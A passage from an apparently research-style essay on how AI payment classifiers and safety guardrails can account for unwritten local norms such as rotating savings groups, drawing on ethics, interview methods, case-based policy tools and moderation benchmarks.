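Some people think classifiers should follow the law instead of making these judgements. A software company has no mandate to decide that a city's permit law no longer applies in practice. The city's residents didn't elect the company and can't vote it out, whereas a legislature has to publish its rules and a court will hear objections to them. If Schauer's police officer may not excuse himself from a rule, a developer has even less authority to excuse a stranger.

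Law from outside a community can also be the only protection for people whom a local custom oppresses. Helmke and Levitsky mention Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, which weakened when the federal government enforced its own rules more firmly. A classifier that deferred to the accepted norms of a Southern town in 1950 would have treated segregation as legitimate, and so would one that followed the state's statutes, because segregation was written into those too. A classifier designed to follow the law therefore also needs a rule for which law prevails when two conflict.

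Many laws also bind the vendor without requiring her payment company to enforce them. If officials knowingly leave vendors alone but a guardrail blocks their payments, the company is enforcing the law more strictly than the state does, though nobody elected it to do so. Written law may even defer to custom. Constitutional reforms in Ecuador, Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, for example, recognised a variety of indigenous laws. The legal position is most convincing where the law places a duty on the company itself, such as reporting suspicious payments.

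### The norms of the setting

In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2015) argues that people feel their privacy has been violated when information flows in a way that is inappropriate to its social setting, such as health care, education or family life. In her theory, which she calls contextual integrity, each setting has norms for who sends and receives the information, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it moves. A mortgage applicant who signs a waiver expects the credit bureau to send her report to the bank, but she would have good reason to object if it sent the same report to her landlord.

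The theory covers information, but it extends naturally to payments. Twelve equal sums sent to a neighbour who pays them out to members in turn fit the norms of a savings group, while the same sums sent to a stranger who promises a profit do not. People who have lived with a practice for years have often worked out what keeps participants honest, so an outsider who overrides them may unknowingly remove a safeguard.

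Nissenbaum compares an established norm with the alternative at three levels rather than assuming the norm is right. The first is who gains and who loses, including shifts in power. The second is fairness, freedom and other general values. The third is how well each arrangement serves the purposes of the setting. For example, loose rules on access to medical records would defeat the purpose of health care if they made patients avoid diagnosis. She notes that new technology has often replaced poor arrangements that had become entrenched.

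Bribery fails this test however common it is. The two-dollar payment gives the clerk power over applicants, burdens the poorest most, and undermines the permit office's purpose.

Someone still has to define a setting's purpose, and that may be a powerful company. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory would systematically favour data-hungry corporations over individuals if it became a legal standard. Prégent (2025) questions in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* whether the theory can judge systems that severely disrupt established social practices. A payment guardrail could be such a system. If it blocked savings groups for long enough, their members would go back to cash, and payments like theirs really would become abnormal on the platform.

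### Harm to people who have not agreed

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others. A classifier built on this principle would classify a practice by who gets hurt and whether they accepted the risk, regardless of permits or customs. No company can know the laws and customs of every district, but it can often ask the people involved what they agreed to. The principle also fits the purpose of a fraud policy. The classifier would easily distinguish an honest savings group from a treasurer who lies to strangers.

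Consent is an imperfect test because people can agree to something without much choice or understanding. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, points out that consent may not be free if refusing means giving up too much. It may not be informed either, because a short explanation leaves out details that matter and hardly anyone reads a full one. Patients agree to surgery without fully understanding the consent forms they sign, and in her view this works because doctors are trained, certified and professionally supervised. Members of a savings group are protected in a similar way by knowing their neighbours. People who buy from an unlicensed medicine seller may have no such protection.

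### A medicine seller and a moneylender

The positions differ on two hypothetical cases. In the first, Rosa keeps a village shop four hours by bus from the nearest pharmacy. She has no licence, and she tells her agent to order antibiotics and the common painkiller paracetamol from a wholesaler.

Joseph lends fish sellers 100 dollars at dawn, without a licence and above the legal limit on interest. On a good day a seller turns the 100 dollars into 130, repays 110 in the evening and keeps 20. If her fish spoils, Joseph adds 10 percent a day to the balance, and after a week she owes 195 dollars.

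| | Law as written | Norms of the setting | Harm without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's paracetamol | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Rosa's antibiotics | Block | Probably allow | Block |
| Joseph's one-day loan | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Joseph's growing debt | Block | Block | Allow, if she understood the terms |

Someone judging by local norms would compare Rosa's antibiotics with the likely alternative, no treatment. For a child with pneumonia, the lack of other treatment is a strong reason to let the order through. Someone judging by consent would notice that careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant infections, which spread to people who never bought from Rosa.

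For the growing debt, the two views give the reverse results. The fish seller agreed to the terms at dawn and nobody else owes the money, so the debt is acceptable on the consent view. It is not acceptable on the other view, because credit in this market exists to buy stock, and a debt that grows while she has nothing to sell no longer serves that purpose.

Both lenient answers look weak. The villagers can't observe resistance or a wrong dose, so their acceptance of Rosa's antibiotics is little evidence about the danger. The fish seller couldn't easily refuse Joseph's terms if he was the only person lending at that hour. Following the law gives a better answer in both places, but the villagers would lose the paracetamol and the fish seller would lose the morning's fish. A reasonable approach would be to identify who bears the harm, and to trust their acceptance if they would notice the harm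 and could realistically refuse. If either condition fails, the company has better grounds for relying on the law.

### When lenders and borrowers disagree

Helmke and Levitsky define informal institutions by shared expectations and deliberately leave out shared values. Joseph and his borrowers all expect interest of 10 percent a day, though they may disagree about whether it is fair. If a developer asked whether the terms were normal, they would all say yes.

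People may also follow a custom because they fear what would happen if they refused. In the Ghanaian study that Helmke and Levitsky cite, most civil servants believed they would face significant social consequences, such as losing standing in their community, if they put official rules above their obligations to kin. Foot-binding in China lasted for centuries and then disappeared within a generation, possibly because many families had complied without wanting to.

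It would be more informative to ask the people who do worst under a rule whether they would keep it if they could change it, and what they would lose by leaving. It also matters whether people switch roles. A member who waits longest for the pot in one round of a savings group may receive it first in the next, so most members have a reason to want fair rules. Joseph doesn't have that reason, because he never borrows from the fish sellers.

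Disagreement about a practice isn't enough to justify blocking it, because a block also favors one side. If a guardrail stopped all of Joseph's loans, a seller who made 20 dollars a day from them would lose 120 dollars in a six-day week. The guardrail could instead allow the morning loan and the evening repayment, and ask the borrower to confirm any later deduction from her account. This would protect her from automatic charges, though Joseph might then refuse to lend to anyone who withheld confirmation.

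### Fraudsters who look like neighbours

Once a company exempts savings groups, fraudsters have a reason to imitate them. In the earlier example, 600 savings groups and 400 frauds have account records that look alike. Suppose the company approves any account whose payment notes mention a "susu". At first, 90 percent of the groups and 10 percent of the frauds use the word, so the company approves 540 groups and 40 frauds, and 93 percent of the approved accounts are honest. If the fraudsters learn the rule and 90 percent of them start using the word, the company approves 540 groups and 360 frauds. The honest share falls to 60 percent, the same as if the company had approved every account.

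The word fails as proof because, like the barcode on the doorjamb, it is easy to supply even when the fact it is meant to prove is false. Confirmation from the payers is harder to fake, especially if the company contacts them using details it held before the group began. A fraudster could still recruit accomplices, but that takes more effort than typing a word.

No such check will catch a treasurer who runs a real group and then steals from it. If she disappears with the ninth week's 240 dollars, the four members still waiting have each paid in 180 dollars, 720 dollars in total, and received nothing. The eight who have had their turn are each 60 dollars ahead. If a monitor identifies the account as a savings group, it can at least detect on Friday night that the payout hasn't left and warn the members before they send a tenth payment.

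## How can developers learn norms that people do not write down?

A monitor can warn a savings group about a late payout only if its developers know how such groups work. If the developers asked a treasurer for her group's rules, she would probably say that everyone pays 20 dollars on Friday and one member takes the pot. She might not mention that members swap turns when a child is ill, or that the group turned somebody away last year, because she makes these decisions as they come up and has never needed to explain them.

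### Why people give the official version

Asking people about rules encourages them to describe how things should go. Herrmann (2026) writes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that everyday practice in companies and public institutions depends less on formal regulations than on conventions that a group develops gradually and expects its members to follow. A treasurer's short summary of her group probably leaves out such conventions.

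Some people also can't put what they know into words. *4D-ARE* (2026) gives "I just see the pattern" as the typical answer when experts are asked how they know that inventory problems caused a low completion rate. It does not count how many experts gave that answer.

Concrete cases make the question easier to answer. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) examined what instructors had done about students' use of AI, which could differ from what they had wanted to do. The interviewers therefore spent most of each interview on the most memorable things the instructor had tried, including the failures, and kept real assignments and exam questions in view to prompt more detail.

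A fixed list of answers can hide local knowledge too. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states looked for harmful or inappropriate output from image generators and chose the type of harm from a menu. Their comments under "Other" described failures that the menu didn't cover, including clashes with local norms. But only 15.3 percent of submissions had a comment, and in Nigeria the share was 0.3 percent, so the researchers left Nigeria out of that analysis. An "Other" box is easy to add, but a developer can't tell from an empty one whether people had no problems or didn't bother to write.

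### One incident at a time

Fieldwork lets researchers observe practices that people might forget to mention. Orr learned what the repair manuals left out by riding along with the technicians. A developer could similarly spend Fridays with a treasurer to see who pays late and how she responds. This takes months, covers very few groups, and may miss the rare crisis that would be most informative.

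Developers can instead interview people about past incidents, which is cheaper. The best-known version is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989. *BC Protocol* (2026) describes it as reconstructing how an expert reasoned in a high-pressure situation. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which applies the idea to records for AI agents, explains that questions about specific incidents recover cues, judgements and strategies missing from routine records.

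In a hypothetical interview of this kind, the developer asks the treasurer about the last time she was unsure whether to pay someone. She recalls that Amina wanted her turn early, to pay for a funeral. The developer establishes the order of events, then returns to the decision to ask what the treasurer noticed, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. The treasurer let Amina take her turn early because Amina had paid faithfully through an earlier round and her sister had promised to cover any payments she missed. She would have refused a newcomer. The developer has now learned that the order of payouts can change, that a completed round counts as a reference and that a relative can act as guarantor, none of which was in the treasurer's summary of the rules.

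Working through a task together can also help. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) interviewed five senior software engineers and included a 40-minute exercise in which they divided a task into steps and pointed out the hardest judgements. The paper reports that this brought out reasoning that interviews alone often miss, though five engineers are too few to show how much the exercise added.

The main drawback of interviews is the time they take. Hour-long interviews with three people from each of twenty savings groups take sixty hours, before anyone has transcribed or compared them. People also remember dramatic incidents better than ordinary ones, and tend to tell stories in which they behaved well. A second account of the same incident, from Amina or her sister, would be a useful check.

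How the developer uses the story also matters. *BC Protocol* points out that engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used such interviews to write if-then rules for expert systems. If the developer reduces Amina's story to another rule, "allow an early payout for a funeral", the company loses the treasurer's reasons.

Interviews can also put informal workers at risk. A vendor who explains how she trades without a permit may be describing an offence, and a tax inspector could use notes about her weekly takings. To reduce the risk, the developer could have a traders' association or a university conduct the interviews, record no names, and pass on only composite cases with the places and amounts changed. Participants could strike out anything they don't want shared. Some risk would remain. A court may be able to demand the notes, and a bank with a duty to report suspicious activity can't promise to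 keep everything it hears confidential. A case can also draw inspectors to a whole market without naming anybody in it. The interviewer has to explain these risks beforehand, and some people will reasonably decline to take part.

### A success, a failure and the fact that changed

Interviews produce stories, but someone must still work out which details matter. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a method for this called O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. They argue that an AI system often receives an organisation's procedure without the exceptions, judgements and repairs that make it work, and they divide what is missing into four gaps.

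The boundary gap is the lack of any record of where a rule fails. A payment company writes down when to hold an account, but doesn't record which holds turned out to be mistakes. The runtime-value gap arises when staff know which fact matters but don't know it for the current case. They may realise that it matters whether the payers know one another, but not know whether these twelve payers do. The responsibility gap is a failure to specify who should find out, as when a policy sends "complex cases" to a reviewer without telling her what to establish. The learning gap arises when a company responds to a mistake by adding an exception for one treasurer, without working out what it had failed to consider.

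The table applies the procedure to the savings group, with invented cases.

| Stage | What the developer records | Savings group |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | A judgement that could be wrong, and where it applies | We should hold any personal account that collects equal sums from several people and quickly pays them out |
| IS | When the judgement holds | An organiser recruited strangers online, paid eight of them in turn and vanished with the ninth pot. A hold would have saved it |
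| BUT | A real case in which it failed | Twelve neighbours used the same arrangement. The hold delayed a member's rent, and nobody had cheated anyone |
| Comparison | The fact that changed | Whether the payers know one another |
| Question | What to find out next time | Do these payers know one another? |
| ACTION | What the company does with the answer | Contact the payers, then release the money or keep holding it |
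| RESULT | What happened | Did the pot reach the member whose turn it was? |

The BUT case has to add information. "The rule fails when the account isn't suspicious" only reverses the rule, so a reviewer has nothing to check. Li and Zhao use Δ for the set of relevant facts that must change to explain why the judgement held in one case and failed in the other, and they aim for exactly one such fact (|Δ| = 1). If Δ is empty, the BUT case probably just restates the rule. If Δ contains several facts, the developer should split the comparison.

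Suppose the members of a legitimate savings group know one another, while a fraudulent organiser collects money from strangers and promises everyone a profit. A developer who compared the two cases and noticed only that the payers in the fraud were strangers would release the money in a pyramid scheme among friends. The developer also needs a case in which neighbours who knew one another lost money to an organiser who promised a profit. From that case, the developer can learn to ask a second question, whether anyone expects to receive more than they pay in.

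Li and Zhao call an unanswered question of this kind a "suspension". Staff can see from it which fact is missing, which they can't from an instruction to "use your judgement". If the answer is in a database, the software can look it up. If someone has to talk to the payers, the reviewer knows what to find out. In one of their examples, a company's rule is to sympathise with upset customers before discussing solutions, but a customer who keeps asking for a refund amount grows angrier each time the agent sympathises. The useful lesson is that the agent misjudged what the customer needed, not that sympathy was wrong. Next time, the agent should find out whether the customer wants to be heard or wants to know the amount.

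The result may confirm the existing boundary, move it, or reveal a fact that the questions don't cover. The boundary might move, for example, if the company required all twelve payers to know one another and then found that a group with one member's cousin abroad worked well. For an uncovered fact, suppose twelve close neighbours all confirm the arrangement, but the treasurer lends the pot to her brother over the weekend and he can't repay it. The developer couldn't have predicted that from how well the neighbours know one another, and so needs a new question about who may use the money before the payout.

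The weak point is choosing which fact explains the difference between two cases. Perhaps it mattered only whether the payers could find the treasurer if she ran off, not whether they knew one another. A savings group at a large factory could help test this, since its members may be strangers but all know where she works. Li and Zhao accept that several explanations may fit a pair of cases and leave the choice to people who know the field. They also suggest that if people can state a rule fluently but can't recall a case in which it failed, the rule is probably a slogan, and the interviewer should ask about something narrower.

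### When to stop, and why silence misleads

A developer can't collect cases forever. Suppose each new case has a probability *p* of revealing a relevant fact that the record doesn't yet contain. The chance of seeing *T* cases in a row with nothing new is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. After such a run, Li and Zhao's bound, at a confidence level of 1 − *δ*, is

*p* ≤ 1 − *δ*^(1/*T*) ≤ ln(1/*δ*) / *T*.

For 300 cases and 95 percent confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the bound is ln(20)/300, or just under 1 percent. The developer can't make a stronger claim than that about the next case. The list of questions may still be incomplete, and a company that sees 10,000 such accounts a year could meet about 100 that its questions don't cover.

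The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and that the process producing them doesn't change. If the 300 cases are ten weekly payouts from each of 30 groups, and each group does the same thing every week, the developer has about 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to 9.5 percent. The bound fails if the company collects cases only from customers who appeal, if savings groups start using a new app that changes how they pay, or if people keep the most revealing incidents to themselves. If people report only one in five of the incidents that would reveal a new fact, 300 cases with no new facts are consistent with a true rate of about 5 percent.

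Li and Zhao call this last problem "silence-induced false stability". Orr's technicians told their stories to colleagues over lunch, but a similar story in a company's database becomes a dated record of who did what wrong. The treasurer who lent the pot to her brother has the most instructive story in the market, but she also has the most to lose by telling it. As more people learn that the company keeps such records, they may stop sharing new facts, and the developer could conclude from their silence that the work is finished.

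One remedy is for the company to keep only the lesson of a story, such as "a treasurer lent out the pot before the payout", and delete the name, date and amount. It could also keep these records away from anyone who decides whether to close accounts. Li and Zhao raise such measures as open design questions. Even with the details deleted, people will know which treasurer it was if a market has only one savings group. Deleting them also means that nobody can check the story later or return to it when a different fact matters.

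Li and Zhao argue from examples and report no trial. Their small program checks the logical point that a known exception and an unanswered question look the same if a record shows only whether the rule's normal condition holds. They propose an experiment in which people or AI systems would work either from the original rules or from the same rules with failures and questions added. The test would include exceptions that the people who wrote the rules hadn't seen and cases with the deciding fact removed. Li and Zhao say the method would look weaker if analysts couldn't agree on which facts matter, or if an ordinary checklist worked just as well.

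### A library of cases

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues had groups of people work through questions that someone might ask a chatbot and judge which kinds of answer are acceptable. They aimed to build a collection of these questions and judgements, and tried the process on legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases, many from an online forum where people ask for legal help. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers in the United States and Britain. The experts saw each case with five styles of answer, including a content warning, a follow-up question and specific advice. They explained which styles they would accept and which facts their choice depended on. For a question from a company that sells data about its mobile game players, those facts included whether any players were children and whether advertisers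 also collected data. GPT-4 then rewrote the case several times, changing one such fact, so that advertisers collected nothing in one version and shared everything they collected in another. Members of the public would then rate the answers and correct implausible cases.

The process suits the savings group. A developer could start with the treasurer's ordinary Friday, ask people which facts would change their minds, and generate versions in which the payers are strangers or someone has promised a profit. But Feng and colleagues chose their experts by degrees, licences and professional practice. The same criteria would bring in bank compliance officers and leave out every treasurer. Feng and colleagues also report no ratings from the public and no test of whether a model behaved better with the collection. They acknowledged that lawyers reason from precedent mainly in Western legal systems,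 and wanted future workshops to include experts on other traditions.

One successor to the project, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), by a legal scholar who has since begun working with the team, identifies the main benefit as guidance by detailed example. A model might extrapolate from what a set of cases has in common, which could be more predictable than applying an abstract principle, though this is still an argument about what should happen.

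Members of the same team later studied how experts write policies. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) began with 19 workshops in early 2024, at which OpenAI and its collaborators worked with nine mental-health experts. The researchers then built an editor in which a small group could draft a policy and immediately see how a chatbot following it would answer sample conversations. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health or law, in eight groups. Each group also used a simpler editor that had a chatbot but no built-in scenarios or automatic review of the draft. Of the statements written with the full editor, 51.9 percent contained something not found in published AI policies, compared with 18.2 percent of those written with the simpler one.

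When the experts rated another group's policies, they considered the two sets similarly important and agreed with them to a similar degree, so new statements aren't necessarily better. GPT-4.1 filtered the statements before two members of the research team made the final decisions about novelty, and the two members' initial agreement was moderate. The study shows that good tools can help experts think of more, but it can't show that a chatbot following their policies would make fewer mistakes.

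### Voting on the case as well as the rule

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with students instead of experts. In *PolicyCraft*, they built a website where a community writes its own rules by arguing about cases. Anyone can attach a case to a rule and answer two questions about it, whether the rule as written allows the case and whether it should. If most people would allow something the rule forbids, the site shows a warning and suggests an edit. The labeller whose mother ran a savings group could have used the second question to record what she knew.

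The researchers tried the site in two university classes that were deciding how students could use generative AI. They randomly divided the 68 students so that in each class one group used the full site and the other used a version with rules and discussion but no separate cases. After three days, the students voted on their own group's rules.

| | Class 1, no cases | Class 1, cases | Class 2, no cases | Class 2, cases |
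|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Average disagreement (entropy, 0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In both classes, about three-quarters of the rules written with cases won majority support, compared with 23 and 37 percent of those written without cases. But in the second class, the two groups produced almost the same number of rules with majority support, eight and seven. The cases mainly helped students in that class write fewer rules that lacked majority support, which is useful, but a smaller benefit than the percentages suggest.

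The students with cases also found it easier to understand why others disagreed with them. They based 32 percent of their edits on a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19 percent in the other groups. This is the study's best evidence that cases helped knowledge pass between people. The total share of edits based on specific cases was similar (58 and 53 percent), so people evidently think in cases whether or not the software helps them share those cases.

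Students from outside the classes didn't rate either set of rules significantly higher. Some found the case-based rules clearer, while others thought them too detailed to keep track of, and one instructor wanted to merge several that overlapped. There were only four groups, and one persuasive student in a group of 20 can affect everyone's votes. The instructors, who were also among the researchers, edited the best-supported rules into official course policies, so the results were at least good enough to use.

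### Cases that a program invents

People writing a rule tend to think of the case that annoyed them, so *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent other awkward cases. The system lets members of an online community write instructions for a shared chatbot and preview its responses before a change takes effect. It looks for phrases in the instructions that are vague, too narrow or likely to have bad side effects. It then writes a message that might expose the problem, runs the chatbot on it, and keeps the case if the reply shows the problem.

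In an online test, 90 people each compared two sets of five cases for the same instruction, one from Botender and one from a program that wrote ordinary test cases. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instruction. Average ratings for individual cases differed less. Botender's cases scored 4.1 for revealing improvements and 3.9 for being open to disagreement, compared with 3.5 and 3.2 for the other program's cases.

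The researchers then gave the system to 31 people from six communities on Discord, a chat platform, for five days. The participants made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into effect, such as directing a band's fans to its merchandise or replying to angry messages in the voice of a cowboy calming his horse. One group hesitated over a proposed "gaslighting" task after seeing the chatbot dismiss people's feelings in the test cases. Participants reported that 59 percent of their edits responded to specific cases, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using the system.

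Participants saved 800 cases, 95 percent of which came from the program. The design encouraged this, because the program presented new cases after every edit and saved any case a participant voted on. Each participant received 100 dollars and had to create or edit a proposal every day. The trial shows that members of a community can work this way for a week, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show that their chatbots came to fit local norms better than they otherwise would have.

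A model can invent only the kinds of cases its training has equipped it to produce, and synthetic data about culture has the same limit. Given a rule against collecting money for other people, a model might suggest a collection for a colleague's birthday but miss the savings-group member who takes her turn early for a funeral. Li and Zhao sensibly suggest that AI propose counterexamples and questions, while people decide whether an incident is genuine and what its result means. For savings groups, a treasurer could supply the first story, and the model could then produce variations.

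### Who speaks for the group

The 31 people in the Botender trial came from communities with 594 members in total. All five members of the smallest community took part, but six of the 429 in the largest did, and by default three votes were enough to change the chatbot for everybody. The participants agreed strongly that the chatbot reflected their community's norms, but the researchers didn't ask members who had no part in designing it. The one participant who didn't want to continue was an administrator who thought administrators should be able to remove a task without a vote.

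A savings group has similar inequalities. A developer will meet the treasurer first, because her name is on the account, and she may believe that nobody minds the fines for late payment. Bringing the members together might not correct her. In the PolicyPad study, Feng and colleagues saw that even professionals rarely challenged one another, and members who need the treasurer's goodwill have more reason to keep quiet.

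PolicyCraft offers a partial remedy, because its users can't see how others voted on a case until they have voted themselves. The developer could also interview members separately and look for people who have left the group or lost money in it. If the accounts conflict, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) provides a possible rule. That study of people paid to do potentially distressing content work gave priority to the workers' descriptions of harm over the accounts of task designers and platform staff. By that rule, the treasurer would be a good source on how the fines work, but a member who left because of them would be a better source on whether they harm members.

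These measures have limits. Neighbours notice who talks to the interviewer, former members are hard to find, and someone who left after a quarrel has her own motives. Kuo and colleagues concede in both studies that their software can't overcome differences in power by itself. Members' votes are only advisory if the company makes the final decision.

A company also can't hold workshops with every savings group in a country. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents, each set up from one person's views, deliberate on that person's behalf. The researchers acknowledge the usual difficulty with representation, that decisions are made for people rather than by them. A more practical difficulty is that an agent set up from the treasurer's summary of her rules would repeat the official version to all the other agents.

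### How much to publish

A community can correct a company's record of its norms only if it can read the record, but publishing the record also lets fraudsters read it. Suppose a bank publishes a case in which it released held money because twelve payers confirmed that they were neighbours and expected no profit. The next fraudster will warn his victims that the bank may call and coach them to give the same answers.

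The company could publish the norm and the reasons for it but keep private how it checks the answers. It might say that it asks whether payers know one another, but not which of them it contacts or what else it compares their answers with. It can also favour evidence that is hard to fake, such as a completed earlier round, which takes months of real payments.

This kind of secrecy does not last, because every honest group that goes through the check learns what the company asked, and members talk. It also prevents the treasurer from pointing out that a check is based on a misunderstanding. The company could let a few trusted members of savings groups inspect the full record in confidence, but the first volunteer would probably be a treasurer, and the company would have to decide whom to trust.

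## How can a system use local norms without turning them into brittle rules?

Suppose the payment company has learned from interviewing savings groups to ask two questions about an account like the treasurer's: whether the payers know one another, and whether anyone expects to receive more than they pay in. It still has to apply these questions to thousands of accounts whose holders it has never met. A rule such as "allow twelve equal weekly payments from neighbours" would be brittle, meaning that it would work on the cases it came from but fail when circumstances changed slightly. It would stop the group in the week a thirteenth member joined, and a fraudster could easily satisfy it.

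A fraudster called Victor could recruit twelve strangers online, promise them a profit and tell them to send 20 dollars every Friday with "susu" in the payment note. He could pay the pot to eight of them in turn, planning to disappear with the ninth pot. For eight weeks, his account record would look just like the treasurer's. The company could try to tell the two accounts apart by writing an exception into its policy, comparing both accounts with past cases, asking for the missing fact, or using a reviewer who knows such groups.

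### Writing an exception into the policy

If the model reads the policy at run time, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the company only has to add a sentence: "This ban does not cover groups whose members know one another and take turns receiving the full pot, unless someone has promised a profit." OpenAI uses its internal version of the model in a similar way, often launching products with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks in practice.

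Detailed policies seem to reduce unnecessary flags. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models different amounts of the platform's policy. The models flagged random posts roughly half as often when they had detailed rules and exceptions as when they had only the list of forbidden categories. But the model has to be able to use the policy. A version of Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was built from, even when it was given the full policy.

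Exceptions are harder to apply than simple bans because they make one rule depend on another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, written by a language model, each with its own three policies. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the hardest expressed similar rules in the terms of an invented framework. A model had to name every rule the conversation broke, about six on average, and no others. The table shows how often models got the whole set right.

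| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 came first overall on a score that also gives credit for near matches.

This is a harsh test, because a single mistake among 29 rules counts as a failure. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would have to judge about 96 percent of rules correctly both to get 54 percent of the 16-rule policies exactly right and to get 35 percent of the 29-rule policies exactly right. Much of its drop between those levels may therefore come from the longer policies rather than any special trouble with exceptions. By the same rough estimate, gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 94 to 87 percent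 per rule, so it got worse at judging each rule. It mostly recovered when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy that affected that rule. A payment company could do the same by checking the ban on collecting money and its exception separately from the rest of the policy.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how trained reviewers would perform. Stronger models have also come out since. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer guard trained to apply policies that developers write. On its makers' own test, the 8-billion-parameter version identified exactly which rules were broken in 77.2 percent of cases where the policy had 51 to 100 rules. This test differs too much from Zhang and colleagues' to compare the scores, but the result suggests that even a small guard can handle a long policy.

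The kind of mistake matters more to the treasurer than the score. Once policies contained exceptions, most models made most of their errors on the exception rules. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase fitted it, even though the context ruled it out. Victor's "susu" is such a phrase. A model making this error would excuse him because of that word, although neither account's record shows whether the payers know one another. The exception depends on that fact, so somebody still has to supply it.

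A reviewer can't fully rely on the model's explanation either. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. The model may also be weaker in some languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85 percent on general-knowledge questions in Spanish and 60 percent in Yoruba. OpenAI tested languages only in chat, so these scores don't show how well the model classifies payment notes in Yoruba.

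### Whose norm is it?

The company could also apply an exception to the wrong people. In the treasurer's group, a relative may vouch for a member who wants her turn early. Elsewhere, the same custom might let a family push a reluctant sister into debt.

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models can identify whom a norm applies to. It contains 3,323 norms, each labelled as universal, like the ban on torture, or specific to one of 49 countries, like the Chinese custom of not standing chopsticks upright in rice. When asked about each possible country separately, the worst model linked 33 percent of the local norms to at least one country other than the labelled one. Some of these links may be correct, because neighbouring countries share customs and the benchmark accepts only one country per norm. Distant places can share customs too, such as savings groups in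 West Africa, the Caribbean and Mexico.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 write misleading statements about the norms, and asked the models to assess them. The models accepted or mishandled 2 to 17 percent of statements that presented a local custom as binding on everyone. They did the same with 44 to 87 percent of statements that presented a universal protection as a local custom. The higher figures may overstate the danger, since a model that agrees that torture is unacceptable in Sweden is not wrong. But a company that writes local exceptions should worry about this kind of error, because Victor could say that in his group's tradition nobody may ask for their money back. Models that were better at labelling norms as universal or local didn't make fewer harmful mistakes on the misleading statements (*r* = 0.09).

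The company could record where each exception is supposed to hold. *Signals Are Not States* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) proposes this for classroom AI. Every rule would name its intended setting, and the system would lower its confidence or decline to judge outside that setting. It would also store observations separately from interpretations, so that "the pupil did not speak" never automatically becomes "the pupil is not engaged". The payment company could likewise record "twelve equal deposits" without recording "illicit collection". It might also note that the exception about relatives came from four groups in one market, whose members meet daily. If a group of online colleagues relied on that exception, the system would ask a question instead of assuming the custom applied. Bagheri Nezhad hasn't tested the design, and a description of the setting can go out of date as easily as the rule.

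### Deciding by precedent

The company could keep the cases from its interviews and compare new accounts with them, instead of turning the interviews into rules. A precedent is a decided case that, together with its reasons, guides later decisions.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports an early test of deciding cases by precedent. The cases were comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity. For each new case, a program found the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model then marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the outcomes of the chosen precedents determined the decision. For comparison, other participants and the same kind of model decided from written guidelines.

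Deciding by precedent matched the correct answers significantly more often than deciding by guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for models. This gain depended on the precedents being binding. When people could see the past cases but decide as they liked, they did no better in those four groups than with guidelines. In the fifth group, a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, binding precedents made no significant difference, but free use of the cases improved accuracy by 20 points.

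These gains show that precedents help people decide as a community has decided before. The precedents and the answers counted as correct came from the same past decisions, so the test couldn't measure whether those decisions were fair. If the payment company has wrongly held savings groups' money for years, following precedents will make it do so more consistently.

Precedents may also help less when the written rules are good. Majumdar and colleagues tested the same models with detailed policies and with examples of past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with its best set of examples. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so the comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for either method. With commercial models, using examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as using the policy. Open models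 ran more than six times slower with examples. Cases may have helped Chen and Zhang's participants more because their written rules were ordinary community guidelines, which leave much unspecified.

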